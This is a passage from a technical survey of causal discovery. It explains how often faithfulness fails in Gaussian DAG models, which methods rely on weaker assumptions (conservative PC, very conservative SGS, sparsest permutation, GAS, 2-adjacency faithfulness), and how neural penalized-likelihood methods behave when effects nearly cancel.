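For trees, ℓ is 1 and m is the number of arrows on the longest path, which is 2 for a star and p − 1 for a chain. In the simulations of Lin and colleagues, chains violate strong faithfulness more often than stars with the same number of variables. With ten variables and λ = 0.001, the formula gives the opposite order, 0.83 for the star and 0.13 for the chain, because C is 120 for the star and 1/40,320 for the chain. The formula is reliable only at much smaller λ, so the simulations are a better guide for finite samples.

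Complete graphs, in which every pair of variables is adjacent, illustrate the same problem. Lin and colleagues used computer algebra to check all the surfaces for complete graphs with up to six variables and found no singularities. Draisma (2018), in *Partial correlation hypersurfaces in Gaussian graphical models*, proved that there are none for any number of variables. The violating fraction of a complete graph therefore shrinks in proportion to λ as λ approaches zero, which is the best possible rate and better than the rate for a chain. But with ten variables there are 11,520 layers to add up, and Lin and colleagues find that the behaviour at λ = 0.001 is still very different from the limit.

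### Separating weak arrows from cancellations

Uhler and colleagues tested whether most violations came from weak arrows by repeating the simulations with every coefficient at least c in absolute value, for c = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If they did, PC would mainly miss effects too small to matter. This restriction removes weak arrows but still allows strong effects to cancel.

In trees, the restriction greatly reduces the violating fraction. Only one path connects each pair of variables, so there are no other paths whose effects could cancel it, and the covariance is at least c raised to the length of the path. Long paths are still a problem, because in a ten-variable chain with c = 0.5, the product of the nine coefficients can be as small as 0.5^9, or about 0.002.

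The restriction helps less for single cycles and makes hardly any difference for bipartite graphs. In the bipartite graph with source X1, middle variables X2 to X9 and final variable X10, the covariance of X1 and X10 given a set S of middle variables is proportional to the sum of a(1, j)·a(j, 10) over the middle variables Xj not in S. Two strong paths can cancel exactly, for example if their contributions are 0.8 × 0.5 and −0.5 × 0.8. The sum has at least two terms for 247 choices of S, and any of these sums can come close to zero.

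Such a near-cancellation can cause PC to make an error even though X1 and X10 are not adjacent. PC should delete the line between X1 and X10 only after conditioning on all eight middle variables. If one of the sums is nearly zero, PC deletes the line too early and records a separating set that omits at least two middle variables. If PC keeps the lines from an omitted variable Xj to X1 and X10, it then returns X1 → Xj ← X10, which reverses the arrow from Xj to X10, however strong that arrow is.

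In random ten-variable graphs, the restriction helps when the graph is sparse but makes little difference when it is dense. The explanation that PC misses only negligible effects is therefore plausible for trees, but not for graphs with many parallel paths. With suitable experiments, weak arrows would be the only problem, since violations of Mazaheri and colleagues' intervention-based condition are a strict subset of violations of λ-strong faithfulness.

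### Other distributions of the coefficients

All of these fractions depend on how we draw the coefficients, and nobody has shown that real coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1. Uhler and colleagues point out that all the surfaces pass through the origin, so a distribution concentrated near zero, such as a normal distribution, would give more violations, and one concentrated near the edges of the cube would give fewer. Balancing mechanisms such as thermostats also make violations more common.

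Allowing larger coefficients reduces the lower bounds only slowly. If the coefficients range from −r to r, the bounds hold with λ/r in place of λ. For a ten-variable tree at λ = 0.1, raising r from 1 to 2 lowers the bound from 0.61 to 0.37. Getting it below 0.05 would require r to be about 18, and most adjacent variables would then be almost perfectly correlated.

Lin and colleagues prove that the exponents ℓ and m are the same for every density that is positive throughout the cube, although the constant C can change. The rate at which violations disappear therefore does not depend on the distribution being uniform. It can depend on the range of the coefficients, because a larger cube may contain singularities that a smaller one does not. In one four-variable example, the polynomial is a13 times a second factor that is positive while the coefficients stay between −1 and 1. If one coefficient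 can reach −2, both factors can be zero at the same point, and the fraction gains a factor of −ln λ.

Drawing coefficients uniformly also excludes some correlation matrices, as Wang (2023) notes in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*. With two variables and noise variances of one, for example, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, propose sampling uniformly from all correlation matrices that satisfy the Markov condition for the graph.

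For a complete graph, this alternative samples uniformly from all correlation matrices, because they all satisfy the graph's Markov condition. By a standard result, a partial correlation ρ given k of the other variables then has a density proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((p − k)/2 − 1). With three variables, the six layers add up to about 6.8λ, close to the 6.7λ for uniform coefficients. With ten variables, the expected number of partial correlations below λ is about 21,400·λ, or 21 at λ = 0.001. This is an average, and small partial correlations may occur in clusters, so it does not guarantee that every sampled matrix has one. At least for complete graphs, the problem also arises without uniform coefficients.

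### Noise variances and other kinds of data

Neither Uhler and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues calculate the volumes for unequal noise variances. However, dividing each variable Xi by the standard deviation σi of its noise makes the noise variances equal. This changes the coefficient aij to aij·σi/σj but leaves all partial correlations unchanged, so a model with unequal noise variances is equivalent to one with equal variances and a different distribution of coefficients.

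Suppose the noise in an effect has three times the standard deviation of the noise in its cause. The rescaled coefficient then ranges only from −1/3 to 1/3, and the probability that its absolute value is below 0.1 rises from 10% to 30%. If the cause has the larger noise, the probability falls. Rescaling only multiplies the sum a13 + a12·a23 by σ1/σ3, so unequal noise neither creates nor removes an exact cancellation between the direct and indirect effects of X1 on X3.

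For discrete variables, the violating fraction also depends on the measure of association and the parameters used to describe the distribution. Klimova, Uhler and Rudas (2014) make this point in *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions*, noting that discrete data have no single standard measure of association. Suppose X and Y are binary and the probabilities of Y = 1 given X = 0 and given X = 1 are independent and uniform. The difference between the two probabilities is below 0.1 in absolute value in 19% of cases. Yule's Q, which is (odds ratio − 1)/(odds ratio + 1) and also ranges from −1 to 1, is below 0.1 in absolute value in only about 7%. An estimate of the percentage of discrete distributions that are nearly unfaithful therefore means little unless both the measure and the parameters are specified. *Since Faithfulness Fails* extends the estimates to nonlinear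 models.

### Counting only what PC needs

λ-strong faithfulness covers every pair and every conditioning set, while PC needs only the restricted version. For ten-variable cycles, this reduces N from 46 to 28, or to 19 if we count only adjacent pairs. The bounds at λ = 0.1 are then 0.95 and 0.86 instead of 0.99, and at λ = 0.01 they are 0.25 and 0.17 instead of 0.37.

Restricting the condition to adjacent pairs does not change the bounds for trees and bipartite graphs. The tree bound already used only adjacent pairs. The curved surfaces used to derive the bipartite bound also belong to adjacent pairs, and the restricted condition allows conditioning sets of up to eight variables because the source has eight neighbours. In the simulations with random ten-variable graphs, counting only adjacent pairs slightly reduced the violating fraction, mainly in sparse graphs.

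Using smaller conditioning sets would remove more of the surfaces. *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (Sondhi and Shojaie, 2018) shows that sets of at most two variables are enough for several families of large, sparse random graphs if long paths contribute little to the correlations. With ten variables, this limit reduces the maximum number of partial correlations from 11,520 to 1,665.

These volumes measure how often an assumption fails, not how often PC returns a wrong graph. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) reports that, in experiments on random graphs, PC recovers even the skeleton poorly when there are many variables. The paper attributes this to faithfulness being less likely to hold in larger graphs. This explanation fits the results of Uhler and colleagues, but larger graphs also require more tests, each of which can go wrong, and the experiments do not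 separate the two causes.

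## Weaker assumptions and the methods built on them

Strong faithfulness usually fails in simulated graphs of ten variables, so several methods rely on weaker assumptions. These methods leave some answers undecided or require much more computation. None of them identifies the true graph in the exact-cancellation example, where X1 affects X3 directly and through X2 and the two effects sum to zero.

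### Detectable and undetectable failures

A failure of faithfulness is detectable if the distribution is not faithful to any DAG. Someone who knew all the conditional independences could then tell, without knowing the true graph, that faithfulness had failed. The failure is undetectable if the distribution is faithful to a wrong graph, as in the case of the exact cancellation.

A method can test for detectable failures, so it only has to assume that the undetectable ones do not occur. In 2008, Zhang and Spirtes worked out how little this requires. Besides the Markov condition and minimality, they need triangle-faithfulness, which applies only to triangles, meaning three variables that are all adjacent to one another. For a triangle X, Y, Z it requires the following:

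- If Y is a non-collider on the path X – Y – Z, then X and Z are dependent given every set that omits Y.
- If Y is a collider on that path, then X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y.

Under these three assumptions, any remaining failure of faithfulness is detectable. Adjacency-faithfulness, which requires adjacent variables to be dependent given every set of other variables, implies both minimality and triangle-faithfulness.

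The gap between triangle-faithfulness and full faithfulness depends on the graph. In the three-variable model, triangle-faithfulness rules out all three possible cancellations, so the two assumptions are equivalent. The ten-variable bipartite graph from the previous section contains no triangles, so all of its models are triangle-faithful, even though nearly all of them violate strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01. Random graphs lie between these extremes. With ten variables, they contain about 1.3 triangles on average if each variable has an average of two neighbours, and about 21 if each has an average of five.

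### Conservative PC

The conservative PC algorithm of Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang keeps adjacency-faithfulness but drops orientation-faithfulness. It builds the skeleton as PC does. For an unshielded triple X – Y – Z, PC then looks only at the one separating set it recorded for X and Z. Conservative PC instead tests X and Z given every subset of their neighbours and compares all the sets that separate them:

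- If none of these sets contains Y, it makes Y a collider.
- If all of them contain Y, it makes Y a non-collider.
- If some contain Y and others do not, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

If the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold and every test is correct, then all of the algorithm's conclusions are correct. If orientation-faithfulness also holds, the output is the same as PC's.

An example from Spirtes and Zhang shows how this helps. Let W be a common cause of X and Z, which both affect Y:

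X = W + e1,  Z = W + e2,  Y = (1/2)·X + (2/3)·Z + e3

W and the noise terms are independent with variance one. The covariance of X and Z is 1, and it becomes zero when we condition on W, as the graph implies. But it also becomes zero when we condition on Y, because the weights were chosen for this example to produce that cancellation. The covariances of X and Z with Y are 5/3 and 11/6. Their product and the variance of Y are both 55/18, so the conditional covariance is 1 − 1 = 0.

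PC stops at the first separating set it finds, so it returns the right graph if it tests W first, but makes W the collider instead of Y if it tests Y first. Conservative PC finds both sets, marks both triples as ambiguous, and returns the four correct edges without arrows.

Conservative PC does not help in the exact-cancellation example. After wrongly deleting the line between X1 and X3, it tests the pair again under both possible conditioning sets. Only the empty set separates them, so the algorithm finds no conflict and returns X1 → X2 ← X3 without marking anything as ambiguous. The repeated tests can reveal conflicting evidence about a direction, but the algorithm does not use them to restore a deleted line.

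### Doubting the missing lines

Spirtes and Zhang go a step further with an algorithm they call "very conservative SGS". (SGS is a slower predecessor of PC that tests every pair given every subset of the other variables.) It assumes only the Markov condition, minimality and triangle-faithfulness, and treats each deleted line as provisional:

1. Delete the line between two variables if any set separates them, and record the pair as "apparently nonadjacent".
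2. Classify unshielded triples as conservative PC does. If a triple is ambiguous, its outer variables cannot be adjacent, because that would violate triangle-faithfulness. Their missing line is therefore confirmed.
3. List every equivalence class that fits the results so far, and check whether each satisfies the Markov condition. If they all do, confirm the remaining missing lines.

This helps in the earlier example where the direct effect of X1 on X3 cancels the effect along X1 → X2 → W → X3. Conservative PC returns the same wrong chain as PC, X1 – X2 – W – X3. Very conservative SGS finds the same three lines, but the chain fails the Markov check, so the algorithm leaves every missing line unconfirmed. Its output is incomplete but contains no error.

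The check passes in the three-variable cancellation because the collider satisfies the Markov condition. The algorithm therefore wrongly confirms that X1 and X3 are not adjacent.

The check can also be too strict. In the example with W, X, Z and Y, three equivalence classes fit the ambiguous marks. One makes both W and Y colliders, which would make X and Z independent with nothing held fixed. Since X and Z are dependent, this class fails the check, and the absence of a line between W and Y stays unconfirmed although it is correct. Spirtes and Zhang suspect that one passing class would be enough, but they have no proof.

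Zhalama and colleagues also assume only triangle-faithfulness, but they start from two faster algorithms, conservative PC and the score-based search GES, and add elements of each to the other. PC never checks whether its final graph fits the data. GES does, so with unlimited normally distributed data it cannot stop at the chain above, which leaves a dependence unexplained. But GES doesn't check whether the separating sets agree with the directions it returns. In their simulations, the additions made both algorithms more robust and seemed to matter even for distributions that were only close to unfaithful.

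### k-triangle-faithfulness

Triangle-faithfulness rules out exact cancellations in triangles but allows near-cancellations, which cause the same errors in finite samples. Spirtes and Zhang therefore propose a quantitative version for linear models with normal noise. For a triangle X, Y, Z, k-triangle-faithfulness requires

|ρ(X, Z | S)| ≥ k · |e(X, Z)|

where e(X, Z) is the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z, with all variables standardized, and k is a positive constant. The requirement covers every set S that omits Y if Y is a non-collider, and every set that contains Y if Y is a collider. Like the k-Constraint, it rules out the near-cancelling model with a13 = −0.35 unless k is small.

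Unlike λ-strong faithfulness, this assumption allows arrows to be arbitrarily weak. No method can reliably find such arrows, so Spirtes and Zhang do not count a missing line as an error. They prove that a conservative version of SGS is then uniformly consistent, meaning that the worst-case probability that it returns a false line, a false arrow or a false non-collider goes to zero as the sample size grows.

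For finite samples, the orientation step uses a threshold L. The algorithm classifies a triple only if the partial correlation given the separating set differs by at least L from the partial correlations given the sets on the other side of the comparison. The threshold helps when, for example, X and Z are adjacent parents of Y and a test wrongly finds them independent given a set containing Y. Without the threshold, the algorithm might then call Y a non-collider.

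1. In a large sample, such a mistake is likely only if the partial correlation is small, say below 0.02.
2. If k = 0.5, the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z is then below 0.04.
3. Some set that omits Y gives a partial correlation of at most the coefficient divided by √J, where J is the smallest variance any standardized variable has given all the others. If J = 0.25, this is below 0.08.
4. The two partial correlations therefore differ by less than 0.10. If L is at least 0.10, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous.

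With a larger L, the algorithm marks more triples as ambiguous and makes fewer errors. This protects against weak arrows, but not against a near-cancellation that violates the assumption. In the model with a13 = −0.35, the two partial correlations of X1 and X3 are 0.045 and −0.26. They differ by about 0.3, which is more than L = 0.1, so at that setting the algorithm still returns the wrong collider whenever the test fails to detect the correlation of 0.045.

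Spirtes and Zhang also estimate the strength of each arrow. If the Markov check fails, their procedure returns "Unknown" for every pair. If it passes, the procedure returns zero for each missing line. For each variable whose lines all have a direction, it regresses the variable on its parents and returns the regression coefficients. It returns "Unknown" for every other pair. The worst-case probability that any reported coefficient is off by more than a given amount goes to zero as the sample grows.

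A procedure that always returned "Unknown" would also meet this standard. This one gives informative answers for some distributions, but Spirtes and Zhang suspect that it returns "Unknown" more often than necessary. For the three-variable model without a cancellation, "Unknown" is the only defensible answer, because the data do not determine the direction of any of the three arrows.

According to Wang, the number of tests grows as p²·2^(p − 2), where p is the number of variables. For 20 variables, testing every pair given every subset of the others takes about 50 million tests. Many of these tests condition on large sets, which reduces their power. The proofs also assume that the number of variables stays fixed as the sample grows. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, or whether the changes to the algorithms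 make them more accurate in practice.

Wang extends the assumption beyond linear models by defining the strength of an arrow X → Y as the largest change in the distribution of Y that a change in X can produce when the other parents of Y are held fixed. Uniform consistency then also requires that the conditional distributions change smoothly and that their densities stay above some positive constant.

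### Choosing the sparsest graph

Other methods look for the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. They assume that the equivalence class of the true graph is the only one with this minimum number. Raskutti and Uhler proposed this "sparsest Markov representation" assumption and showed that it is strictly weaker than faithfulness.

The sparsest permutation algorithm tries every ordering of the variables. For each ordering, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. It then returns the graph with the fewest arrows.

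In the exact-cancellation example, four of the six orders give three arrows, including the true order X1, X2, X3. The orders X1, X3, X2 and X3, X1, X2 give only two, because X1 and X3 come first and are independent, so there is no arrow between them and both become parents of X2. The algorithm therefore returns the wrong collider X1 → X2 ← X3. The sparsest graph is wrong here because the cancellation makes X1 and X3 independent even though the true graph has an arrow between them.

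Longer indirect paths change the result. In the table below, X1 always has a direct effect on X3 that cancels its effect along one indirect path, and there are no other extra independences. As the indirect path gets longer, a graph without an arrow between X1 and X3 needs more arrows to account for the remaining dependences.

| Indirect path | Arrows in the true graph | Fewest arrows without a line X1 – X3 | Sparsest graph |
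|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 → X3 | 3 | 2 | Wrong |
| X1 → X2 → W → X3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| X1 → X2 → V → W → X3 | 5 | 6 | Right |

PC wrongly deletes the line in all three cases, so in the last one the sparsest graph is an improvement on PC's result. Sparsity does not help with the ambiguous example above, where either W or Y could be the collider between X and Z, because both versions have four arrows and satisfy the Markov condition. A program that returns a single sparsest graph gives no sign of this ambiguity, which Conservative PC reports.

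There are p! orders of p variables, which is 40,320 for 8 variables and 3.6 million for 10. Sara van de Geer and Peter Bühlmann studied a version based on likelihood instead of tests. Their ℓ0-penalized estimator maximizes the log-likelihood minus a fixed penalty for each arrow, as in BIC. Their 2013 analysis covers datasets with more variables than samples.

They assume the permutation beta-min condition instead of strong faithfulness. This condition concerns the coefficients from regressing each variable on those before it in a given order. For every order of the variables, at least a fixed proportion of the nonzero coefficients must exceed, in absolute value, a noise level of about √(log p / n) multiplied by a factor that depends on how sparse the graph is. Such a coefficient is zero exactly when the corresponding partial correlation is zero, so the condition concerns the same dependences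 as strong faithfulness. It is more lenient because it allows exact cancellations and some small nonzero coefficients.

The conclusion is correspondingly weaker. Van de Geer and Bühlmann prove that the estimated graph has about as many arrows as the sparsest one, and that its coefficients are close to the correct regression coefficients for the order it has selected, which need not be the causal order. In the exact-cancellation example, the estimator can return the collider with accurate coefficients and still satisfy the theorem. Interpreting the graph causally requires also assuming that the true graph is the sparsest.

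Exact score-based search finds the DAG with the best score, whereas a greedy search like GES can miss it. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions*, prove that exact search with BIC finds the true equivalence class in the limit if and only if the true class is the unique sparsest one. Exact search cannot correct an error in the score, so it will miss the triangle if BIC ranks the collider higher.

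Ng and colleagues speed up exact search by first excluding every line whose entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. For normal data, an entry is zero exactly when its two variables are independent given all the others. This step deletes no true line if and only if any two adjacent variables with a common child are dependent given all the other variables. Triangle-faithfulness requires this dependence for every conditioning set that contains the child, so the new condition is much weaker. It holds in the exact-cancellation example, where the first step correctly keeps all three lines, but the score-based search then drops the true line between X1 and X3.

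In simulations with ten variables and 300 samples, this first step kept nearly all the true lines. A standard method that relies on faithfulness found only about 70% of them when variables had five neighbours on average, even with the significance level raised to 50%. In graphs of seven variables, the full procedure was more accurate than PC and a fast version of GES in most settings with 300 samples, but only about as accurate with 10,000.

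The number of variables remains the main limitation. In these experiments, the sparsest permutation algorithm could handle at most 8 variables and ordinary exact search 20. Excluding some edges before the search raised the limit for exact search to 30. A version that searches separately around each variable reached 300, although some runs had not finished after four days.

### Avoiding the misleading test

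An algorithm can also succeed on an unfaithful distribution by never running the test that would mislead it. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, give an example in which their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), does this. The graph has the arrows A → B, A → D, B → D and C → D, and the first three have coefficients 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, A and B are independent given {C, D} although they are adjacent. They remain dependent given D alone, because variation in C weakens the association that conditioning on D creates.

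GAS uses dependences as well as independences to work out which variables come later in the causal order. B and C are independent but become dependent given D, so D must be a common effect of B and C or a descendant of one. GAS then leaves D out of the conditioning sets while it examines the earlier variables, so it never tests A and B given {C, D}, and it returns the correct equivalence class.

PC avoids the same test for a different reason. Its first round deletes the lines from C to A and B, so C is no longer a neighbour of either, and PC never conditions on C when testing A and B. The example therefore shows that GAS can succeed without faithfulness, but not that it is more robust than PC. An algorithm that tests every subset, such as very conservative SGS, would delete the line between A and B.

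Choosing the sparsest graph doesn't help here either, because three equivalence classes tie with four arrows each. One of the other two contains the graph with arrows A → D ← C, D → B and C → B. If that graph had produced the same distribution, PC and GAS would have returned the same output as before and been wrong, so their success depends on which of the possible graphs is the true one.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues designed GAS mainly to reduce the number of tests. In the worst case, the number PC needs is exponential in the largest number of neighbours of any variable. For GAS, it is exponential only in the size of the largest group of variables in the CPDAG that are all joined by undirected lines. On a six-variable dataset of aircraft wing noise, GAS ran 46 different tests and PC ran 104. In simulations with 50 variables, GAS was the most accurate method on dense graphs but less accurate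 on sparse ones, where PC did well.

Nobody yet knows exactly which assumptions GAS needs. In the exact-cancellation example, it returns the wrong collider, as the other methods do, because X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent given X2. GAS treats this pattern as evidence that X2 is a common effect of X1 and X3 or a descendant of a common effect.

### An assumption for XOR relations

The methods so far mostly assume that an arrow produces a dependence that can be detected by testing two variables at a time. In the XOR example with two fair coins and a bell, every pair of variables is independent, so PC removes all the edges in its first round and returns an empty graph. Choosing the sparsest graph leads to a three-way tie, because any of the three variables could be the collider.

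Marx and colleagues define two kinds of association. Two variables are 1-associated if they are dependent given every set of other variables. X is 2-associated with the pair {Y, Z} if any two of the three variables are dependent given every set that contains the third. Their assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, requires every arrow to leave one of these traces. Either its two ends are 1-associated, or each end is 2-associated with a pair made up of the other end and a third variable from its Markov blanket. (A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.)

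The coins and the bell satisfy this assumption but violate adjacency-faithfulness. Marx and colleagues use it to modify an existing algorithm that finds the Markov blanket of a target variable. The original algorithm adds a variable if it is dependent on the target given the variables already included. The modified version also tries conditioning on one further variable. Coin 1 is independent of the bell, but becomes dependent on it given coin 2, so the modified version adds it. They prove that this version recovers the correct Markov blanket under one additional assumption about detecting the other parents of a variable's children. It returns a set of variables without any arrows, and they leave a full graph-learning algorithm to future work.

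An additional variable can sometimes settle the direction. They prove that every 2-association contains a collider, and their example amounts to adding a switch to the bell, so the coins matter only when the switch is on. The switch is then associated with the bell but with neither coin, which identifies the bell as the collider. This works only if the additional variable affects the collider itself.

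The assumption also permits some path cancellations, such as the one along the indirect path X1 → X2 → W → X3, but cancellations within a triangle still cannot be detected.

### What happens in practice

Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, built and tested two methods based on these ideas. The first is designed to keep lines that ordinary tests would delete. It computes how much information two variables X and Y together provide about a third variable Z, beyond what each provides alone:

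J = I(X, Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of variables reveals about another. If J exceeds 0.3 bits, the method does not delete the lines X – Z and Y – Z in its final round of deletions.

Protection in the final round was not enough. In one experiment, Z was the XOR of X and Y with 5% noise, and Z had an effect W. With 10,000 samples, neither the unmodified method nor the method with protection alone recovered both lines into Z in any of 20 datasets. Hourican and Quax traced one sample and found that an earlier stage had already discarded X as a candidate neighbour of Z after conditioning on W. They therefore changed that stage to keep a candidate if adding one more variable to the conditioning set restores the dependence. With both changes, the method recovered both lines in all 20 datasets. Compared with changing the earlier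 stage alone, protection also added about one false line per dataset and lowered the proportion of correct lines in the output from 98% to 74%.

The fixed threshold limits what the method can find. For two fair coins and an XOR relation with 10% noise, J is about 0.53 bits, and protection raised the average share of true lines found from 2% to 100%. With 25% noise, J is 0.19 bits, and the method found 3% of the true lines with or without protection. The bell that rings with probability 0.2 or 0.8 has a J of 0.28 bits, just below the threshold.

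Their second method returns a family of graphs instead of one. Like the sparsest permutation algorithm, it goes through the orders of the variables, but it keeps every minimal graph that satisfies 2-adjacency faithfulness, not just the sparsest. For the coins and the bell, the correct family consists of the three possible colliders. The table gives the number of datasets, out of 50, in which each method's output included every graph in the correct family. Each dataset had four variables and 10,000 samples. Hourican and Quax ran PC only on data from faithful distributions.

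| True relation | Family search | Orienting the first method's skeleton | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 10% noise | 42 | 0 | not run |
| XOR, 45% noise | 48 | 0 | not run |
| XOR, 49% noise | 12 | 0 | not run |
| Faithful chain | 42 | 49 | 49 |

Orienting a single skeleton cannot succeed in the XOR rows, because the three colliders have different skeletons. The family search does well even at 45% noise, where the first method's threshold would be far too high. At 49% noise, weak dependence becomes a problem because the search treats each non-significant test as an independence. Of its 48 non-empty outputs, 36 contained at least one false claim about the graph, mainly that a line was absent. On the faithful chain, PC was more reliable, so the weaker assumption brought no advantage when the stronger one was true.

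The results also depend on which 1-associations the definition rules out. Hourican and Quax count a 2-association between X and {Y, Z} as evidence for an arrow only if X is 1-associated with neither Y nor Z. A looser reading counts it unless X is 1-associated with both. If the two coins used as inputs to an XOR relation land heads with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2, no graph satisfies the stricter version, while four satisfy the looser one.

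The same choice matters for the exact cancellation, where X1 and X2 are 1-associated. The stricter version excludes the true triangle and leaves only the wrong collider. Under the looser version, the family would contain the collider and four orientations of the triangle, including the true one. The user would then at least know that the data cannot distinguish these graphs.

Keeping a whole family of graphs quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With four variables, 188 of 200 searches returned at least one graph. This fell to 108 of 200 with six variables and 51 of 200 with eight, although all of these searches finished. Hourican and Quax stopped all 400 searches with 12 or 20 variables before they finished, and 399 of these had found no acceptable graph. They also applied the method to recordings of six neurons at two successive times, combined with three or four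 simulated variables. They allowed one minute per search, and all 740 searches ran out of time without finding an acceptable graph.

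## How neural discovery methods perform near unfaithfulness

Neural discovery methods fit networks to the data by gradient descent instead of running independence tests, so they can handle nonlinear effects and more variables than an exhaustive search can. But they still keep an arrow only if it improves the fit enough, and when two effects nearly cancel, some wrong graphs fit almost as well as the true one.

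### The common recipe

The approach goes back to NOTEARS, a linear method from 2018. As Yi, He and colleagues explain in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), NOTEARS replaced the search through separate graphs with a search over a matrix of continuous arrow weights. Most later methods combine three parts:

- **Networks.** For each variable, a network takes the candidate parents as inputs and returns a probability distribution for that variable, often a normal distribution.
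- **A penalized likelihood.** The score of a graph is the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty γ for each arrow.
- **An acyclicity constraint.** A smooth function h of the weight matrix is zero exactly when the arrows form no cycle.

NOTEARS penalizes cycles using h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d, where W∘W is the weight matrix with every entry squared, tr is the sum of the diagonal and d is the number of variables. The diagonal entries of the k-th power of W∘W add up to the sum, over all closed routes of length k, of the product of the squared weights along each route, so any cycle makes h positive. With two variables and weights a and b in opposite directions, h = 2·cosh(ab) − 2, which is about (ab)² for small weights and zero only if one of the arrows is missing. The optimizer starts with a mild penalty on h and increases it until h is almost zero.

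Recent versions of this approach include DCDI, SDCD, DiBS and BayesDAG. DCDI keeps the graph parameters separate from the network parameters and can also use experimental data. SDCD uses a faster and more stable acyclicity constraint. DiBS and BayesDAG are Bayesian and return a distribution over graphs. DiBS puts the acyclicity penalty in its prior, while BayesDAG builds on a method that gives each variable a number and allows arrows only from lower to higher numbers.

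### The likelihood gap

In the near-cancellation example (a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5, a13 = −0.35), the correlation ρ of X1 and X3 is only 0.0447. We can calculate how much better the true triangle fits than the wrong collider X1 → X2 ← X3:

1. All triangles fit normal data equally well, so we can write the likelihood of the true graph in the order X1, X3, X2, as p(x1)·p(x3 | x1)·p(x2 | x1, x3).
2. The likelihood of the collider is p(x1)·p(x3)·p(x2 | x1, x3).
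3. The two differ only in whether they use X1 to predict X3. The variance of X3 is 1.2525 without X1 and 1.25 with it.
4. The average log-likelihood of a normal variable is −½·log(variance) plus a constant. The gap is therefore ½·log(1.2525/1.25) = −½·log(1 − ρ²), which is about ρ²/2, or 0.001 per sample.

BIC charges ½·log n for the additional arrow. At 500 samples the arrow improves the log-likelihood by about 0.5 and costs 3.1. The two are equal when

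0.001·n = ½·log n

which gives n ≈ 4,200. Even there, BIC still chooses the collider in about half of all samples because of chance variation, and it takes about 11,000 samples to choose the triangle 95% of the time.

The direct effect is not hard to detect in itself. Deleting only X1 → X3 would worsen the fit by about 0.036 per sample, 36 times as much as the collider does. The collider fits well because it also reverses X2 → X3.

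Many neural methods use a fixed penalty γ instead of BIC. If the score averages the log-likelihood over the samples, any γ above 0.001 removes the arrow, and more data does not restore it. Theorems for DCDI guarantee the right equivalence class with unlimited data if the distribution is faithful and γ is small enough. But how small γ must be depends on the unknown distribution, and no positive value is small enough for every faithful distribution.

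### Adding the error of the networks

The calculation so far assumes that we can fit each conditional distribution with a few parameters, but a neural network has many more. If its first layer has eight units, adding X1 as an input adds eight weights. By the usual large-sample approximation, which holds only roughly for networks, eight unnecessary weights raise the log-likelihood on the training data by about 4 units. Including the real arrow raises it that much only at about 4,000 samples. If BIC counted all eight weights, the break-even point would move from 4,200 samples to about 43,000.

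Scoring the graphs on held-out data avoids rewarding this overfitting, but the difference between their scores is still hard to measure. Even with the correct densities, the per-sample log-likelihood difference between the two graphs has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.045. With 8,000 held-out samples, the average difference is only about two standard errors from zero.

The networks also vary from one training set to the next. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues, 2025) drew 30 training sets from the same five-variable system, fitted a network for every variable and every possible set of parents, and compared the average log-likelihoods on 10,000 held-out samples. With 2,000 training samples, the median variance across training sets was 0.00018. This is a standard deviation of 0.013, 13 times the gap in our example. The comparison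 is rough, because their system is nonlinear and two networks trained on the same data may share part of their error. Still, errors of this size could easily decide which graph gets the better score.

### Estimating λ for nonlinear data

Mateusz Olko and colleagues examine the problem experimentally in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Their claims narrowed between versions. In a 2024 workshop version, they called the faithfulness assumption the key obstacle for neural methods. In the February 2025 preprint, they wrote that neural networks cannot reliably distinguish existing from non-existing causal relationships in finite samples. In the published abstract, they instead blame unavoidable errors in estimating the likelihood score, and they restrict their claim about the harm from unfaithfulness to "neural penalized-likelihood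 discovery methods". Both 2025 versions call for a paradigm shift. The details and figures below follow the preprint.

To measure how close a dataset is to unfaithful, Olko and colleagues adapt λ-strong faithfulness to nonlinear data by replacing ordinary partial correlations with partial Spearman correlations, which use the ranks of the values. For every pair of variables and every conditioning set, they compute the partial correlation and check whether the set d-separates the pair in the true graph. In principle, λ is the largest threshold that the correlations of all d-connected pairs exceed. In a finite sample, the correlations of d-connected and d-separated pairs overlap, so Olko and colleagues choose the threshold, λ̂, that separates the two groups with the highest F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

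By this measure, near-unfaithfulness is common in nonlinear systems too. For sparse random graphs with six variables, only about half of the systems were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1. As in the linear case, the proportion was lower for larger or denser graphs.

The estimate λ̂ is least precise where it matters most. Olko and colleagues drew ten datasets of 10,000 samples from each of 90 five-variable systems and compared the resulting values of λ̂.

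| Range of λ̂ | Number of systems | Standard deviation relative to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 16 | 11% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 25 | 38% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 27 | 48% |
| Below 0.01 | 22 | 71% |

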